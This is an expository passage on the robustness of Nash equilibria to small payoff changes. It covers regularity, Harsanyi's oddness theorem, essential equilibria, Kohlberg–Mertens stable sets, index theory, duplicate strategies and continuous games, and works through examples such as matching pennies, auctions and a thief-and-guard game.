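Rudov and colleagues call an equilibrium regular if it is quasi-strict and this Jacobian is nonsingular. Strict equilibria are always regular, because no player randomises and so there are no indifference conditions to check.

If the payoffs change by a small amount $du$, the probabilities must change by some $ds$ that keeps every player indifferent. To a first approximation,

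$$D_sF\,ds + D_uF\,du = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad ds = -(D_sF)^{-1}D_uF\,du.$$

The implicit function theorem turns this approximation into an exact statement. For all payoffs close enough to $u$, the equations have exactly one solution near $s$, and it varies smoothly with the payoffs. After a small enough change, the actions in use keep positive probability and the unused actions are still worse, so the solution is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium lies nearby, because any equilibrium close to $s$ uses the same actions and solves the same equations. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) adds that the equilibrium is an analytic function of the payoffs near the original game, so a power series describes it there.

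In matching pennies with positive stakes $a$ and $b$, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first actions. The indifference conditions are

$$aq - b(1-q) = 0, \qquad b(1-p) - ap = 0,$$

and the Jacobian with respect to $p$ and $q$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & a+b \\ -(a+b) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $(a+b)^2$, so the equilibrium is regular. Differentiating $q = b/(a+b)$ gives

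$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial a} = -\frac{b}{(a+b)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial b} = \frac{a}{(a+b)^2}.$$

When the stakes are equal, both derivatives grow without bound as the stakes shrink. Each of these games has a regular equilibrium, but no single upper bound on sensitivity holds for all of them.

A moderate derivative doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium will survive a small change either. In the game between the thief and the guard, the determinant is $2(1+d)$ when $d$ is positive, so as $d$ shrinks, the determinant stays near 2 and the probabilities change slowly. The equilibrium still disappears when $d$ reaches zero, because the guard's probability of watching the shed, $d/(1+d)$, falls to zero. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the equilibrium moves smoothly only in some neighbourhood of the game, which may be tiny.

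At $d = 0$ the thief may rob the vault with any probability from 1/2 to 1, and none of these equilibria is regular. When the probability is 1, the thief has an unused action that is just as good, and when it is 1/2, the guard has one. For probabilities in between, every equilibrium is quasi-strict, but only the thief randomises. The thief's indifference condition depends only on what the guard does, so it contains no free probability and its derivative is zero.

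Rudov and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit how players can randomise in any regular equilibrium. If one player uses $m$ actions, the other players must have at least $m-1$ free probabilities between them. So no player randomises alone, and if exactly two players randomise, they use the same number of actions.

Symmetry can simplify the test. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues, 2026) studies symmetric games in which all players use the same mixed strategy and every action has positive probability. The full Jacobian then consists of zeros and copies of a single block, so it is enough to check that this block is nonsingular. If it is, every sufficiently close game has an equilibrium nearby, even if the payoff change breaks the symmetry. If the change keeps the game symmetric, the new game has a symmetric equilibrium nearby.

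### Harsanyi's theorem

Almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of Nash equilibria, all of them regular. Robert Wilson showed in 1971 that the number is finite and odd, and Harsanyi's *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points* (1973) gave a new proof. "Almost all" means that for each number of players and actions, the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero. Because this set is closed, all games close enough to a game outside it are also outside it. Viossat notes that for almost every game, all sufficiently close games have the same number of equilibria.

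To see why irregular equilibria are rare, it helps to work backwards from equilibria to games. In matching pennies, choose a stake $b$ and a probability $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, then solve for the stake $a$ that makes $q$ the equilibrium:

$$a = \frac{b(1-q)}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial q} = -\frac{b}{q^2}.$$

An irregular equilibrium corresponds to a point where this derivative is zero. That requires $b = 0$, and then $a = 0$ as well, so the only exception is a single point in the plane of stakes. Sard's theorem covers the general case. A smooth map between two spaces of the same dimension sends the points where its Jacobian is singular to a set of measure zero. Swenson, Murray and Kar describe Harsanyi's proof this way in *Regular Potential Games* (2017).

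The proof that the number of equilibria is odd follows equilibria through a family of modified games. Harsanyi multiplies each player's original payoff by $1-t$ and adds $t$ times the sum of the logarithms of that player's action probabilities. At $t = 1$ only the logarithms matter, and in the unique equilibrium each player chooses all their actions with equal probability. For smaller positive $t$, every action still has positive probability in equilibrium, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

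As $t$ varies, the equilibria trace out curves. The curve that starts at $t = 1$ has to end at $t = 0$, at an equilibrium of the original game. Any other curve that starts at $t = 0$ also has to end at $t = 0$, because only one curve reaches $t = 1$. If every equilibrium of the original game is regular, exactly one curve ends at each of them. So one equilibrium is connected to the starting point at $t = 1$ and the rest are connected in pairs, which means the number of equilibria is odd. In chicken, the curve from $t = 1$ leads to the mixed equilibrium, and another curve connects the two pure equilibria.

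A game with an even number of equilibria therefore has at least one irregular equilibrium. For instance, Nash's "example of instability" has two equilibria, and only the strict one is regular. According to *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*, any two-player game with finitely many equilibria has at least one regular equilibrium.

### Essential equilibria and Fort's theorem

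An equilibrium is essential, or payoff-robust, if every sufficiently close game has an equilibrium near it. The equilibrium correspondence is lower hemicontinuous at a game exactly when all of the game's equilibria are essential. *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* (van Damme, 1981) proved that every regular equilibrium is essential, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that almost all games have only essential equilibria.

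Wu and Jiang had reached a similar conclusion in 1962 without using regularity. They showed that every finite game has games arbitrarily close to it whose equilibria are all essential. Their result follows from a 1951 theorem by Fort, which Carbonell-Nicolau states and proves in *Essential equilibria in normal-form games* (2010). Fort's theorem is that an upper hemicontinuous correspondence with nonempty, compact values is lower hemicontinuous at most points. For sets of strategy profiles or distributions, compact means closed. The Nash and correlated equilibrium correspondences of finite games meet the theorem's conditions.

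The proof uses the smallest number of balls of a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ that together cover all of a game's equilibria. In any region of games, however small, let $G$ be a game for which this number is lowest, and call the number $n$. By upper hemicontinuity, the $n$ balls that cover the equilibria of $G$ also cover those of every sufficiently close game. Covering the equilibria of any of these games takes at least $n$ balls, so each ball contains at least one equilibrium of each game. Any equilibrium of one of these games is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of some equilibrium of any other.

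So every region contains a smaller region in which changing the payoffs never leaves an equilibrium more than $2\varepsilon$ from the nearest equilibrium of the new game. For each $\varepsilon = 1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, these smaller regions together form an open dense set of games. A game that belongs to all of these sets has only essential equilibria, and by Baire's category theorem such games are dense.

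In the game with the thief, the equilibria at $d = 0$ form a segment of length 1/2, which takes three balls of radius 0.1 to cover. On either side of zero, the game has a single equilibrium, which one ball covers. A search for the game that needs the fewest balls therefore moves away from the tie at $d = 0$.

Fort's "most points" is weaker than Harsanyi's "almost all", because a countable intersection of open dense sets can have measure zero. Even if games with stable equilibria are dense, a randomly drawn game might almost never be one of them. Rudov and colleagues give a lemma that rules this out for finite games. If finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe a dense set, everything outside it lies on finitely many surfaces of lower dimension, which have measure zero. The games at which the Nash correspondence is continuous can be described this way, as can those at which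 the correlated correspondence is continuous. So in almost all finite games, no Nash or correlated equilibrium vanishes after a small enough payoff change. The same holds for pure equilibria, which are all strict in games without ties.

Essential equilibria don't have to be regular. In Solan's three-player game, the equilibrium at $e = 0$ is essential because it is unique, but it splits into infinitely many equilibria when $e$ is positive, which a regular equilibrium can't do.

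### Ties that come from the rules

Swenson and colleagues quote van Damme's view that regular equilibria have "all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect". Rudov and colleagues suggest that arguably only regular equilibria matter for economic modelling. If so, theorists could ignore fragile games as cases that never occur in practice.

But measure zero implies probability zero only if something like a random draw picks the payoffs. As Velez and Brown (2018) write in *Empirical Equilibrium*, "Games of interest are not randomly chosen". Institutions develop over years or centuries, and designers choose rules to achieve particular goals. Velez and Brown note that some mechanisms that are the best or only ones of their kind produce non-generic games, including the second-price auction and median voting.

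In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid. Suppose the row player values the item at 2 and can bid 0 or 2, while the column player values it at 1 and can bid 1 or 3.

| | Bid 1 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Bid 2 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

The game has a strict equilibrium in which both players bid what the item is worth to them. In another equilibrium, the row player bids 0, the column player bids 3, and the item goes to the player who values it less. This second equilibrium depends on a tie in the row player's payoffs, since the row player loses and pays nothing with either bid. Raising the row player's payoff in the bottom right cell by any amount removes this equilibrium. But the auction's rules create such ties, because a losing bidder always gets 0 and a winner's payment never depends on the winner's own bid.

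Voting creates ties in much the same way. Suppose three people choose between A and B by majority vote, and each gets 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. If everyone votes for B, no single voter can change the outcome, so this is an equilibrium even though all three prefer A.

A game played in stages also has ties when we write it as a table. In this example, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent plans how to respond if it does.

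| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two cells in the top row are equal because the incumbent's plan makes no difference if the firm stays out. Staying out is an equilibrium choice whenever the incumbent plans to fight with probability at least 1/2, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If the incumbent's payoff in the top right cell alone rises slightly, accommodating is always better for the incumbent, and the only equilibrium left is for the firm to enter and the incumbent to accommodate.

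### Games close to a tie

Even when payoffs are random, the theorem rules out only exact ties. Suppose we draw two payoffs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that they are equal is zero. But errors of up to $d$ in each payoff can reverse their order whenever they differ by less than $2d$, and the probability of that is

$$1 - (1-2d)^2 = 4d - 4d^2.$$

For $d = 0.01$ this is about 4%. Halving the errors roughly halves the probability.

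A whole game involves many such comparisons. If two players have $n$ actions each, there are $2n$ best responses in total, one to each action of the other player. An error of $d$ in the payoffs may change a best response if the two highest payoffs are within $2d$ of each other. For random payoffs, the probability that no such error can change any best response is $(1-2d)^{2n^2}$. With $d = 0.01$, that is about 85% for two actions each but less than 2% for ten. Almost every random ten-by-ten game therefore has a best response that an error of 0.01 could change, even though the chance of an exact tie is zero. Many of these changes would not affect the equilibria.

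A small error can also have a large effect. In the game with the thief, an analyst who estimates $d$ as −0.005 when it is 0.005 predicts twice the guard's true payoff, even though the estimated and true games each have a unique, regular equilibrium. Genericity guarantees that small enough errors are harmless in almost every game, but how small they must be depends on the game.

### Changing only what could change

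One objection to the examples of auctions, votes and staged games is that they allow the wrong kinds of change. If the bidders' values in the auction are really 2.01 and 0.98, the row player still gets 0 from both losing bids and the column player gets 0.98 from both winning bids, so the equilibrium with the inefficient outcome survives. That equilibrium is therefore not fragile if errors can affect only the bidders' values and not the rules.

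The firm's decision to stay out is just as secure. The game can go only three ways: the firm stays out, it enters and the incumbent fights, or it enters and the incumbent accommodates. Small changes in the players' payoffs from these three outcomes leave the tie in place, and staying out remains an equilibrium choice. The game has infinitely many equilibria but only two equilibrium outcomes, because all the equilibria in which the firm stays out lead to the same one. Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2014), in *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Outcome Game Forms*, credit Kreps and Wilson (1982) with extending the finiteness result to games played in stages.

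If changes are restricted to those that preserve a game's special structure, Harsanyi's theorem no longer guarantees that most of the games considered have stable equilibria. The theorem's exceptions have measure zero in the space of all games, but a class of games with a special structure usually does too, so the exceptions could include the entire class. For example, two-by-two games have eight payoffs and form an eight-dimensional space. Those with an exact potential form only a seven-dimensional set, because their payoffs must satisfy an equation, and those in which both players always get the same payoff form a four-dimensional set.

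Swenson and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that almost all potential games are regular, with "almost all" measured within the class of potential games. They did the same for games with identical payoffs. The map in Harsanyi's proof gives no useful information for these games, so they replaced it with a construction that relies on more recent results about matrices. Viossat notes that almost all two-player zero-sum games have a unique correlated equilibrium.

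However, the finiteness result is false for some structures. Litan and colleagues give an example with three players and three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first player chooses N, E, S or W, the second chooses L or R, and the third chooses U or D.

| | L, U | R, U | L, D | R, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | $a$ | $a$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| E | $b$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| S | $a$ | $c$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| W | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |

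Suppose everyone gets 1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$ and $c$, except that the second player gets 1/2 from $c$. If the second and third players each toss a fair coin to choose an action, each of the first player's four actions gives a 50% chance of $a$. The choice between the third player's actions matters only if the first player chooses N or E, and the third player is indifferent if these two are equally likely. The second player's choice matters only if the first player chooses S or W, and the second player is indifferent if S is twice as likely as W.

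Every way of dividing the first player's choices between the two pairs gives an equilibrium, so the probability of outcome $b$ can be anything from 1/6, if the first player uses only S and W, to 1/4, if that player uses only N and E. Small changes in how much the players value the three outcomes shift this range but don't reduce it to a single value.

The equilibria in which the first player uses all four actions can't be regular, because the other two players have only two free probabilities with which to satisfy that player's three indifference conditions. The third condition holds automatically when payoffs depend only on outcomes, but it would usually fail if all 48 payoffs could vary independently. For instance, a tiny bonus for choosing N or E would stop the first player from mixing all four actions.

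Litan and colleagues also identify structures that have finitely many equilibrium distributions over outcomes for almost all values of the outcomes. This holds if there are three players with two actions each. It also holds for two players if one of them has at most two actions or both have three. With three actions for one player and four for the other, an earlier example by Kukushkin, Litan and Marhuenda again has infinitely many such distributions.

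The analyst also has to decide which changes the game's structure permits, and can't do so from the payoff table alone. In the vote between A and B, all three voters choosing B remains an equilibrium after any small change in how much they value the two outcomes. But if each voter also gets a slight satisfaction from voting for A, the option they all prefer, the only equilibrium is for all three to vote for A.

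## Sets of equilibria that survive every small payoff change

When the shed is worth nothing to the thief ($d = 0$), in equilibrium the guard always watches the vault and the thief can rob it with any probability from 1/2 to 1. No single one of these equilibria survives every small payoff change, but every sufficiently close game has an equilibrium near the segment they form.

The segment survives because it contains all of the game's equilibria. Every nearby game has a Nash equilibrium, and by upper hemicontinuity that equilibrium lies near the segment. The full set of equilibria survives in any finite game for the same reason, but it may include very different ways of playing. A component, which is a maximal connected piece of the set, is a more useful candidate. Every finite game has finitely many components, and Kohlberg and Mertens proved in 1986 that at least one of them survives every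 small payoff change.

### Mistakes and payoff changes

Before 1986, theorists mostly tested equilibria against small mistakes by the players. In Selten's perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy remains a best response when the others occasionally choose each of their other actions by mistake. This only has to hold for one pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero. When $d = 0$, the thief gets nothing from the shed but gets 1 from the vault if the guard goes to the shed by mistake, so the only perfect equilibrium is (T, L), in which the thief always robs the vault.

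Adding an action that nobody should ever use can make another equilibrium perfect. This table adds a third action for each player to Nash's "example of instability".

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| $b$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| $c$ | −3, −3 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibrium $(b, \beta)$ is not perfect without $c$ and $\gamma$. Adding these actions makes it perfect, even though they are always worse than $b$ and $\beta$. If the second player plays $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ by mistake equally often, the first player does better with $b$ than with $a$.

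Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) rules this out by making serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. In an $\varepsilon$-proper profile, every action has positive probability, and if one action gives a player a lower payoff than another, its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Near $(b, \beta)$, the second player loses about 1 by playing $\gamma$ and almost nothing by playing $\alpha$, so $\gamma$ must be much rarer than $\alpha$. The first player then prefers $a$ to $b$, so $(b, \beta)$ is not proper.

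Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. Okada's strictly perfect equilibrium (1981) must survive every pattern of small mistakes, and some games have no such equilibrium.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the row player always chooses T, so the column player is indifferent. The column player has to choose L if the row player plays M by mistake more often than B, and R if B is the more common mistake, so no single equilibrium is close to both answers.

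Any pattern of small mistakes amounts to a small payoff change, because we can replace each cell of the table with the players' expected payoffs when they intend those actions but occasionally slip. An essential equilibrium, which survives every small payoff change, is therefore strictly perfect, and a strictly perfect equilibrium is perfect. *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* (Pahl, 2026) adds that an essential equilibrium is also proper if it remains essential when we duplicate actions.

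An equilibrium can survive mistakes but not payoff changes. At $d = 0$, (T, L) is proper and strictly perfect, since any mistake by the guard makes the vault more attractive to the thief. It still vanishes if $d$ rises slightly, because no mistake has the same effect as making the shed worth robbing while the guard is at the vault.

### Why a solution may have to be a set

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) argue in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that insisting on a single equilibrium is unwarranted. The game with rows T, M and B illustrates one of their reasons. The row player would never choose B, so deleting it shouldn't change the solution. But without B, L is never worse than R for the column player and is sometimes better, which favours (T, L). Deleting M instead favours (T, R). A solution that is unaffected by deleting actions a player would never choose therefore has to include both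 (T, L) and (T, R).

Their other example, also from Kohlberg and Mertens, is a zero-sum game. The table lists only the row player's payoffs because the column player's are their negatives.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 |
| M | 2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the row player first decides whether to take the certain payoff of 1 from T. A player who declines it can choose M, B or a lottery that gives the payoffs of T with probability $\alpha$ and those of M otherwise. Backward induction requires players to plan well even for situations they don't expect to reach. Here it requires the column player to choose L with probability

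$$\frac{4-3\alpha}{8-4\alpha},$$

which falls from about 1/2 to about 1/4 as $\alpha$ goes from near 0 to near 1. But the row player could already create this lottery by mixing T and M, so $\alpha$ should make no difference. The full set of equilibria doesn't depend on $\alpha$. In all of them the row player chooses T, and the column player chooses L with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

Kohlberg and Mertens defined a stable set as a smallest closed set of equilibria that has an equilibrium near it for every pattern of small mistakes. In the game where M and B each give a payoff of at most 1, the stable set contains only (T, L) and (T, R), not the mixtures between them. Hillas and Kohlberg prefer connected sets because each set is meant to describe a single pattern of behaviour. Mertens later revised the definition to require a form of connectedness.

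### The structure theorem

Kohlberg and Mertens looked for sets of equilibria that survive payoff changes by studying all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria. They proved in their structure theorem that the set of these pairs has the same shape as the space of games, meaning that it can be stretched into that space without tearing it or gluing parts together.

For example, suppose one player chooses between payoffs of 0 and $x$, and let $p$ be the probability of choosing the action with payoff $x$. The equilibrium pairs $(x, p)$ form a curve that runs along $p = 0$ for negative $x$, rises vertically at $x = 0$, and continues along $p = 1$ for positive $x$. Let $z = x + p$. Given $z$, we can recover $p$ as the number between 0 and 1 nearest to $z$, and then $x = z - p$. So the map from $(x, p)$ to $z$ straightens the curve into a line.

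Govindan and Wilson, in *Characterization of Hyperstability*, use the same idea for any finite game. Suppose we add a bonus to each of player $i$'s actions and list these bonuses in $g_i$. Let $s$ be an equilibrium of the new game, and let $G_i(s)$ list player $i$'s original expected payoffs from each action. Now define

$$z_i = s_i + G_i(s) + g_i.$$

Given the lists $z_i$, we can recover each $s_i$ as the mixed strategy nearest to $z_i$, then find $g_i$ by subtraction. This works because $s_i$ is nearest to $z_i$ exactly when no other mixed strategy earns more under the new game's payoffs, $z_i - s_i$.

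The strategies and original payoffs are bounded, so the bonuses differ from $z$ by at most a fixed amount. We can gradually remove that difference without affecting what happens far away. The pairs therefore form a sheet above the space of games. The sheet may fold, but it covers each game a net total of once, counting the parts that fold back as −1.

For example, in the coordination game with bonus $t$ for playing B, the equilibria form a single curve. It follows (A, A) forward to $t = 1$, turns back along the mixed equilibrium to $t = -1$, and then goes forward along (B, B). Between $-1$ and $1$ it passes over each $t$ twice forward and once backward, so the net count is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$.

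Over a small enough neighbourhood of any one game, the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria splits into separate pieces, one near each connected component of the original game's equilibria. Each piece covers every game in the neighbourhood the same net number of times, and this number is the component's index. The indices add up to 1, so at least one is nonzero. If a piece missed a nearby game, it would cover that game zero times, and its component's index would be zero. Every component with a nonzero index therefore survives all sufficiently small payoff changes, meaning that the changed game still has an equilibrium near it.

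### Computing the index

A strict equilibrium has index +1. More generally, a regular equilibrium has index +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a Jacobian determinant. Nash's example is the special case of this game with $e = 0$.

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $b$ | 0, 0 | $-e$, $-e$ |

If $e$ is positive, $a$ and $\alpha$ are always the better actions, so $(a, \alpha)$ is the only equilibrium. If $e = -f$ is negative, $(b, \beta)$ is also strict. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses their second action with probability $1/(1+f)$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' probabilities of choosing $a$ and $\alpha$. The players are indifferent when

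$$y - f(1-y) = 0, \qquad x - f(1-x) = 0.$$

The Jacobian with respect to $x$ and $y$ has zeros on the diagonal and $1+f$ elsewhere. Its determinant is $-(1+f)^2$, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1. In matching pennies the corresponding determinant is positive, so the index is +1, as it must be for a unique equilibrium.

As $f$ shrinks to zero, the mixed equilibrium merges with $(b, \beta)$ and their indices cancel.

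| | $e < 0$ | $e = 0$ | $e > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of $(a, \alpha)$ | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Index of $(b, \beta)$ | +1 | 0 | not an equilibrium |
| Index of the mixed equilibrium | −1 | merged with $(b, \beta)$ | none |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the game with the thief, there is only one component at every $d$, so its index is always +1.

The index also helps us find how large a payoff change a component can survive. Govindan and Wilson surround a component with a region that contains no other equilibria. At every profile on the region's border, some player can gain at least a fixed amount $g > 0$ by deviating. If every payoff changes by less than $g/2$, no equilibrium can appear on the border, so none can enter or leave the region. The indices of the equilibria inside still add up to the component's original index, and if that index isn't zero, the region still contains an equilibrium.

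### Why duplicate actions matter

A component with index zero can survive every small change in the original payoffs. Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, credit Hauk and Hurkens (2002) with an example. To remove such a component, we may first have to duplicate actions. A duplicate gives every player the same payoffs as an existing action or mixture of actions, so it adds no new strategic possibilities. But it adds entries to the payoff table that we can change separately.

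Suppose the guard can watch the vault from the front (L) or the back (L′). At first, this choice doesn't affect either player's payoff. Then we change the payoffs slightly, using a small positive number $\varepsilon$.

| | L | L′ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | $\varepsilon$, 1 | 0, $1+\varepsilon$ | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, $3\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the only equilibrium now, the thief robs the vault with probability 3/4 and the guard watches it from each side half the time. While the guard stays at the vault, the two are playing matching pennies for tiny stakes. If the thief robs the vault with probability $p$, the guard is indifferent between the two sides when $3\varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon p$, which gives $p = 3/4$. Without the duplicate, no small payoff change could make 3/4 the only equilibrium value of $p$. Such changes lead to a value near 1/2, to probability 1, or to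 a whole segment of values.

Govindan and Wilson use many duplicate actions to remove any component with index zero. They add each mixed strategy on a fine grid as a separate action, with tiny penalties so that players use only neighbouring grid points. They then change the payoffs slightly differently at each point, which lets them eliminate every equilibrium near the component. For every $\delta > 0$, some version of the game with duplicates has a $\delta$-close game with no equilibrium equivalent to one near the component.

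If the index is nonzero, the same bound on the payoff changes works for all versions, because duplicates don't change how much players can gain on the region's border. This kind of survival is called uniform hyperstability and is equivalent to having a nonzero index. Pahl and Pimienta distinguish it from hyperstability, for which the bound may depend on the duplicates.

They prove that hyperstability is already equivalent to a nonzero index in generic two-player extensive-form games (games written as a sequence of moves). In their main example, the first player can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter the following game.

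| | $\ell$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Entering and playing $(L, \ell)$ is a strict equilibrium, with index +1. In the only other component, the first player stays out because the second would choose $r$ with probability at least 1/3. This component must have index zero, because the indices of all components sum to +1. The game after entry has two equilibria in which the second player chooses $r$ with at least that probability. They are $(R, r)$, with index +1, and a mixed equilibrium, with index −1, so their indices also sum to zero.

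Pahl and Pimienta therefore duplicate some actions in the game after entry and change its payoffs slightly, so that in no equilibrium does the second player choose $r$ that often. With a tiny probability, a chance move sends the players directly into this altered game. The second player can't tell whether chance or the first player's decision led there. If the first player almost always stays out, the second player concludes that it was probably chance, and the two must play an equilibrium of the altered game. But then the second player doesn't choose $r$ often enough to keep the first player out, so the whole component disappears.

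In this game, a simpler change also leaves only $(L, \ell)$. It gives the second player a tiny bonus for planning $\ell$ when the first stays out. The longer construction is still useful because it extends to other games.

### Choosing which equilibria appear

Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023) show in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* that adding duplicate strategies lets us choose which equilibria appear near a component after a small payoff change. We can pick any finite number of points close to the component and label each +1 or −1, as long as the labels add up to the component's index. With suitable duplicates added, an arbitrarily small payoff change then makes those points the only equilibria near the component, with their labels as indices. If the component's index is zero, we can pick an empty set of points, so that no equilibria remain nearby.

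In one game, all the equilibria form a single loop with index +1. One small payoff change leaves a chosen point of the loop as the only equilibrium, with index +1. Another leaves three equilibria, including the same point, which now has index −1. So an equilibrium inside a component has no index of its own that could single it out.

The sign of a component's index still matters because, as Govindan and colleagues note, only equilibria of index +1 can be dynamically stable in generic games, meaning that players who adjust their strategies return to them after a small disturbance. They prove that after almost any small payoff change, a component with a positive index has an equilibrium of index +1 near it. Some small changes leave only equilibria of index −1 near a component with a negative index.

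### Isolated equilibria can have any index

The labels in this theorem are all +1 or −1, but isolated equilibria can have other indices. Pahl proves that for every integer $m$, some three-player game has an isolated equilibrium of index $m$ in which every action has positive probability. In two-player games, such an equilibrium always has index +1 or −1.

For positive $m$, Pahl starts with the equation $z^m = 0$ for a complex number $z$. As $z$ goes once around zero, $z^m$ goes around $m$ times, so the solution at zero has index $m$. The real and imaginary parts give two equations in two unknowns, and Datta's 2003 method turns them into the indifference conditions of a three-player game. For negative $m$, Pahl uses the complex conjugate of $z$.

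Almost every nearby game has only equilibria of index +1 and −1, so an equilibrium of index 5 usually splits into at least five equilibria. Small payoff changes therefore can't eliminate the prediction, but they can make it less precise.

Pahl also finds a simple test for isolated, completely mixed equilibria at which the Jacobian has full rank or one less than full rank. The index of such an equilibrium is 0, +1 or −1, and the equilibrium is essential exactly when its index is nonzero. In three-player games with two actions per player, every isolated completely mixed equilibrium meets this rank condition.

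For example, in a game by Eilon Solan and Omri Solan, three players each choose between their two actions with probability 1/2. If we write $z$, $x$ and $y$ for the amounts by which the first, second and third players' probabilities of their first action exceed 1/2, the indifference conditions are

$$x - y + xy = 0, \qquad y - z + yz = 0, \qquad z - x + zx = 0.$$

The last two give $y = z/(1+z)$ and $x = z/(1-z)$. Substituting these into the first gives

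$$\frac{3z^2}{1-z^2} = 0.$$

The left side touches zero at $z = 0$ but never becomes negative nearby, so the index is zero. With any small bonus for the first player's first action, the left side would have to equal a negative number, so the equilibrium disappears. A bonus of 0.0012 for the second action makes the right side 0.0003, and the equilibrium splits into two, at about $z = 0.01$ and $z = -0.01$.

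If the last equation had been like $z^3 = 0$, the left side would have changed sign at the solution, and the equilibrium would have had a nonzero index. Pahl shows that games with such equilibria exist. They are essential, but a small payoff change can move them comparatively far, just as changing the right side of $z^3 = 0$ by a millionth moves the solution by a hundredth.

It remains open whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index zero and still survive every small payoff change when no duplicate strategies are added. Pahl expects that one can but has no example. Datta's method doesn't settle this, because a game has more payoffs that can change than there are coefficients in the equations the method starts from.

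### How much a robust set predicts

A component can survive every small payoff change and still predict very little. In a game where every payoff is zero, all strategy profiles belong to a single component with index +1. The combined game built by Lehrer and colleagues also has a single component at $e = 0$, and the row player's payoff ranges from 1 to 100 within it.

In generic extensive-form games this problem is much smaller, because all the equilibria in a component lead to the same outcome. They differ only in what players would do in situations that don't arise. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that a set can be a better description than a single equilibrium in such cases. If one player's best choice is the same throughout the set, that player doesn't need to predict more precisely what the other would do.

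They also warn against rejecting a component just because its index is zero. Their example is a game studied by van Damme.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The strict equilibrium (U, L) has index +1, so the component in which the row player chooses T has index zero. In that component, the column player may mix L and C or mix C and R, and either mixture can make T the row player's best choice. Each of these two patterns is stable against mistakes, even in Mertens's stricter sense. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that the patterns might have indices of +1 and −1 if we could treat them separately, and they see no good reason to reject both just because the indices cancel.

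A small payoff change can still remove the whole component. If the column player gets any bonus at (T, L), no equilibrium remains in which the row player chooses T. But such a bonus is possible only if errors can affect single cells of the table and not just the values of the outcomes.

Hillas and Kohlberg acknowledge that their defence of sets has a problem when there are more than two players, because a third player may need a forecast that the first does not. At $d = 0$, the guard should watch the vault wherever the thief's probability lies on the segment. But an insurer setting a premium for the shed would need to know whether the thief never robs it or robs it half the time.

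## Games with infinitely many actions

A strict equilibrium of a finite game survives small payoff changes because every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. A firm that can set any price, or a bidder who can bid any amount, can deviate by as little as they like, and a tiny deviation may barely lower their payoff. Whether an equilibrium survives then depends on what counts as a small change in the game.

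### Small payoff changes with steep slopes

Suppose one person chooses a number $x$ from 0 to 1 and gets $x$. The best choice is 1. Now change the payoff to

$$\tilde u(x) = x - \varepsilon\, e^{2(x-1)/\varepsilon}.$$

The exponential is never above 1, so no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$. But the slope at $x = 1$ changes from 1 to −1, so the person's best choice falls below 1, to $1 - (\varepsilon/2)\ln 2$, or about 0.9965 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

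Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, use the same construction for any number of players with smooth payoffs. They count a profile as an equilibrium if no player gains from a small deviation. Let $v_i(x)$ be the gradient of player $i$'s payoff with respect to that player's own action. If some available move from an equilibrium $x^*$ lowers player $i$'s payoff at a positive rate, they subtract

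$$\varepsilon \exp\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\langle v_i(x^*),\, x_i - x_i^*\rangle\right)$$

from that player's payoff. This reverses the gradient at $x^*$, so the move becomes profitable. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the gradient there changes by twice its original length.

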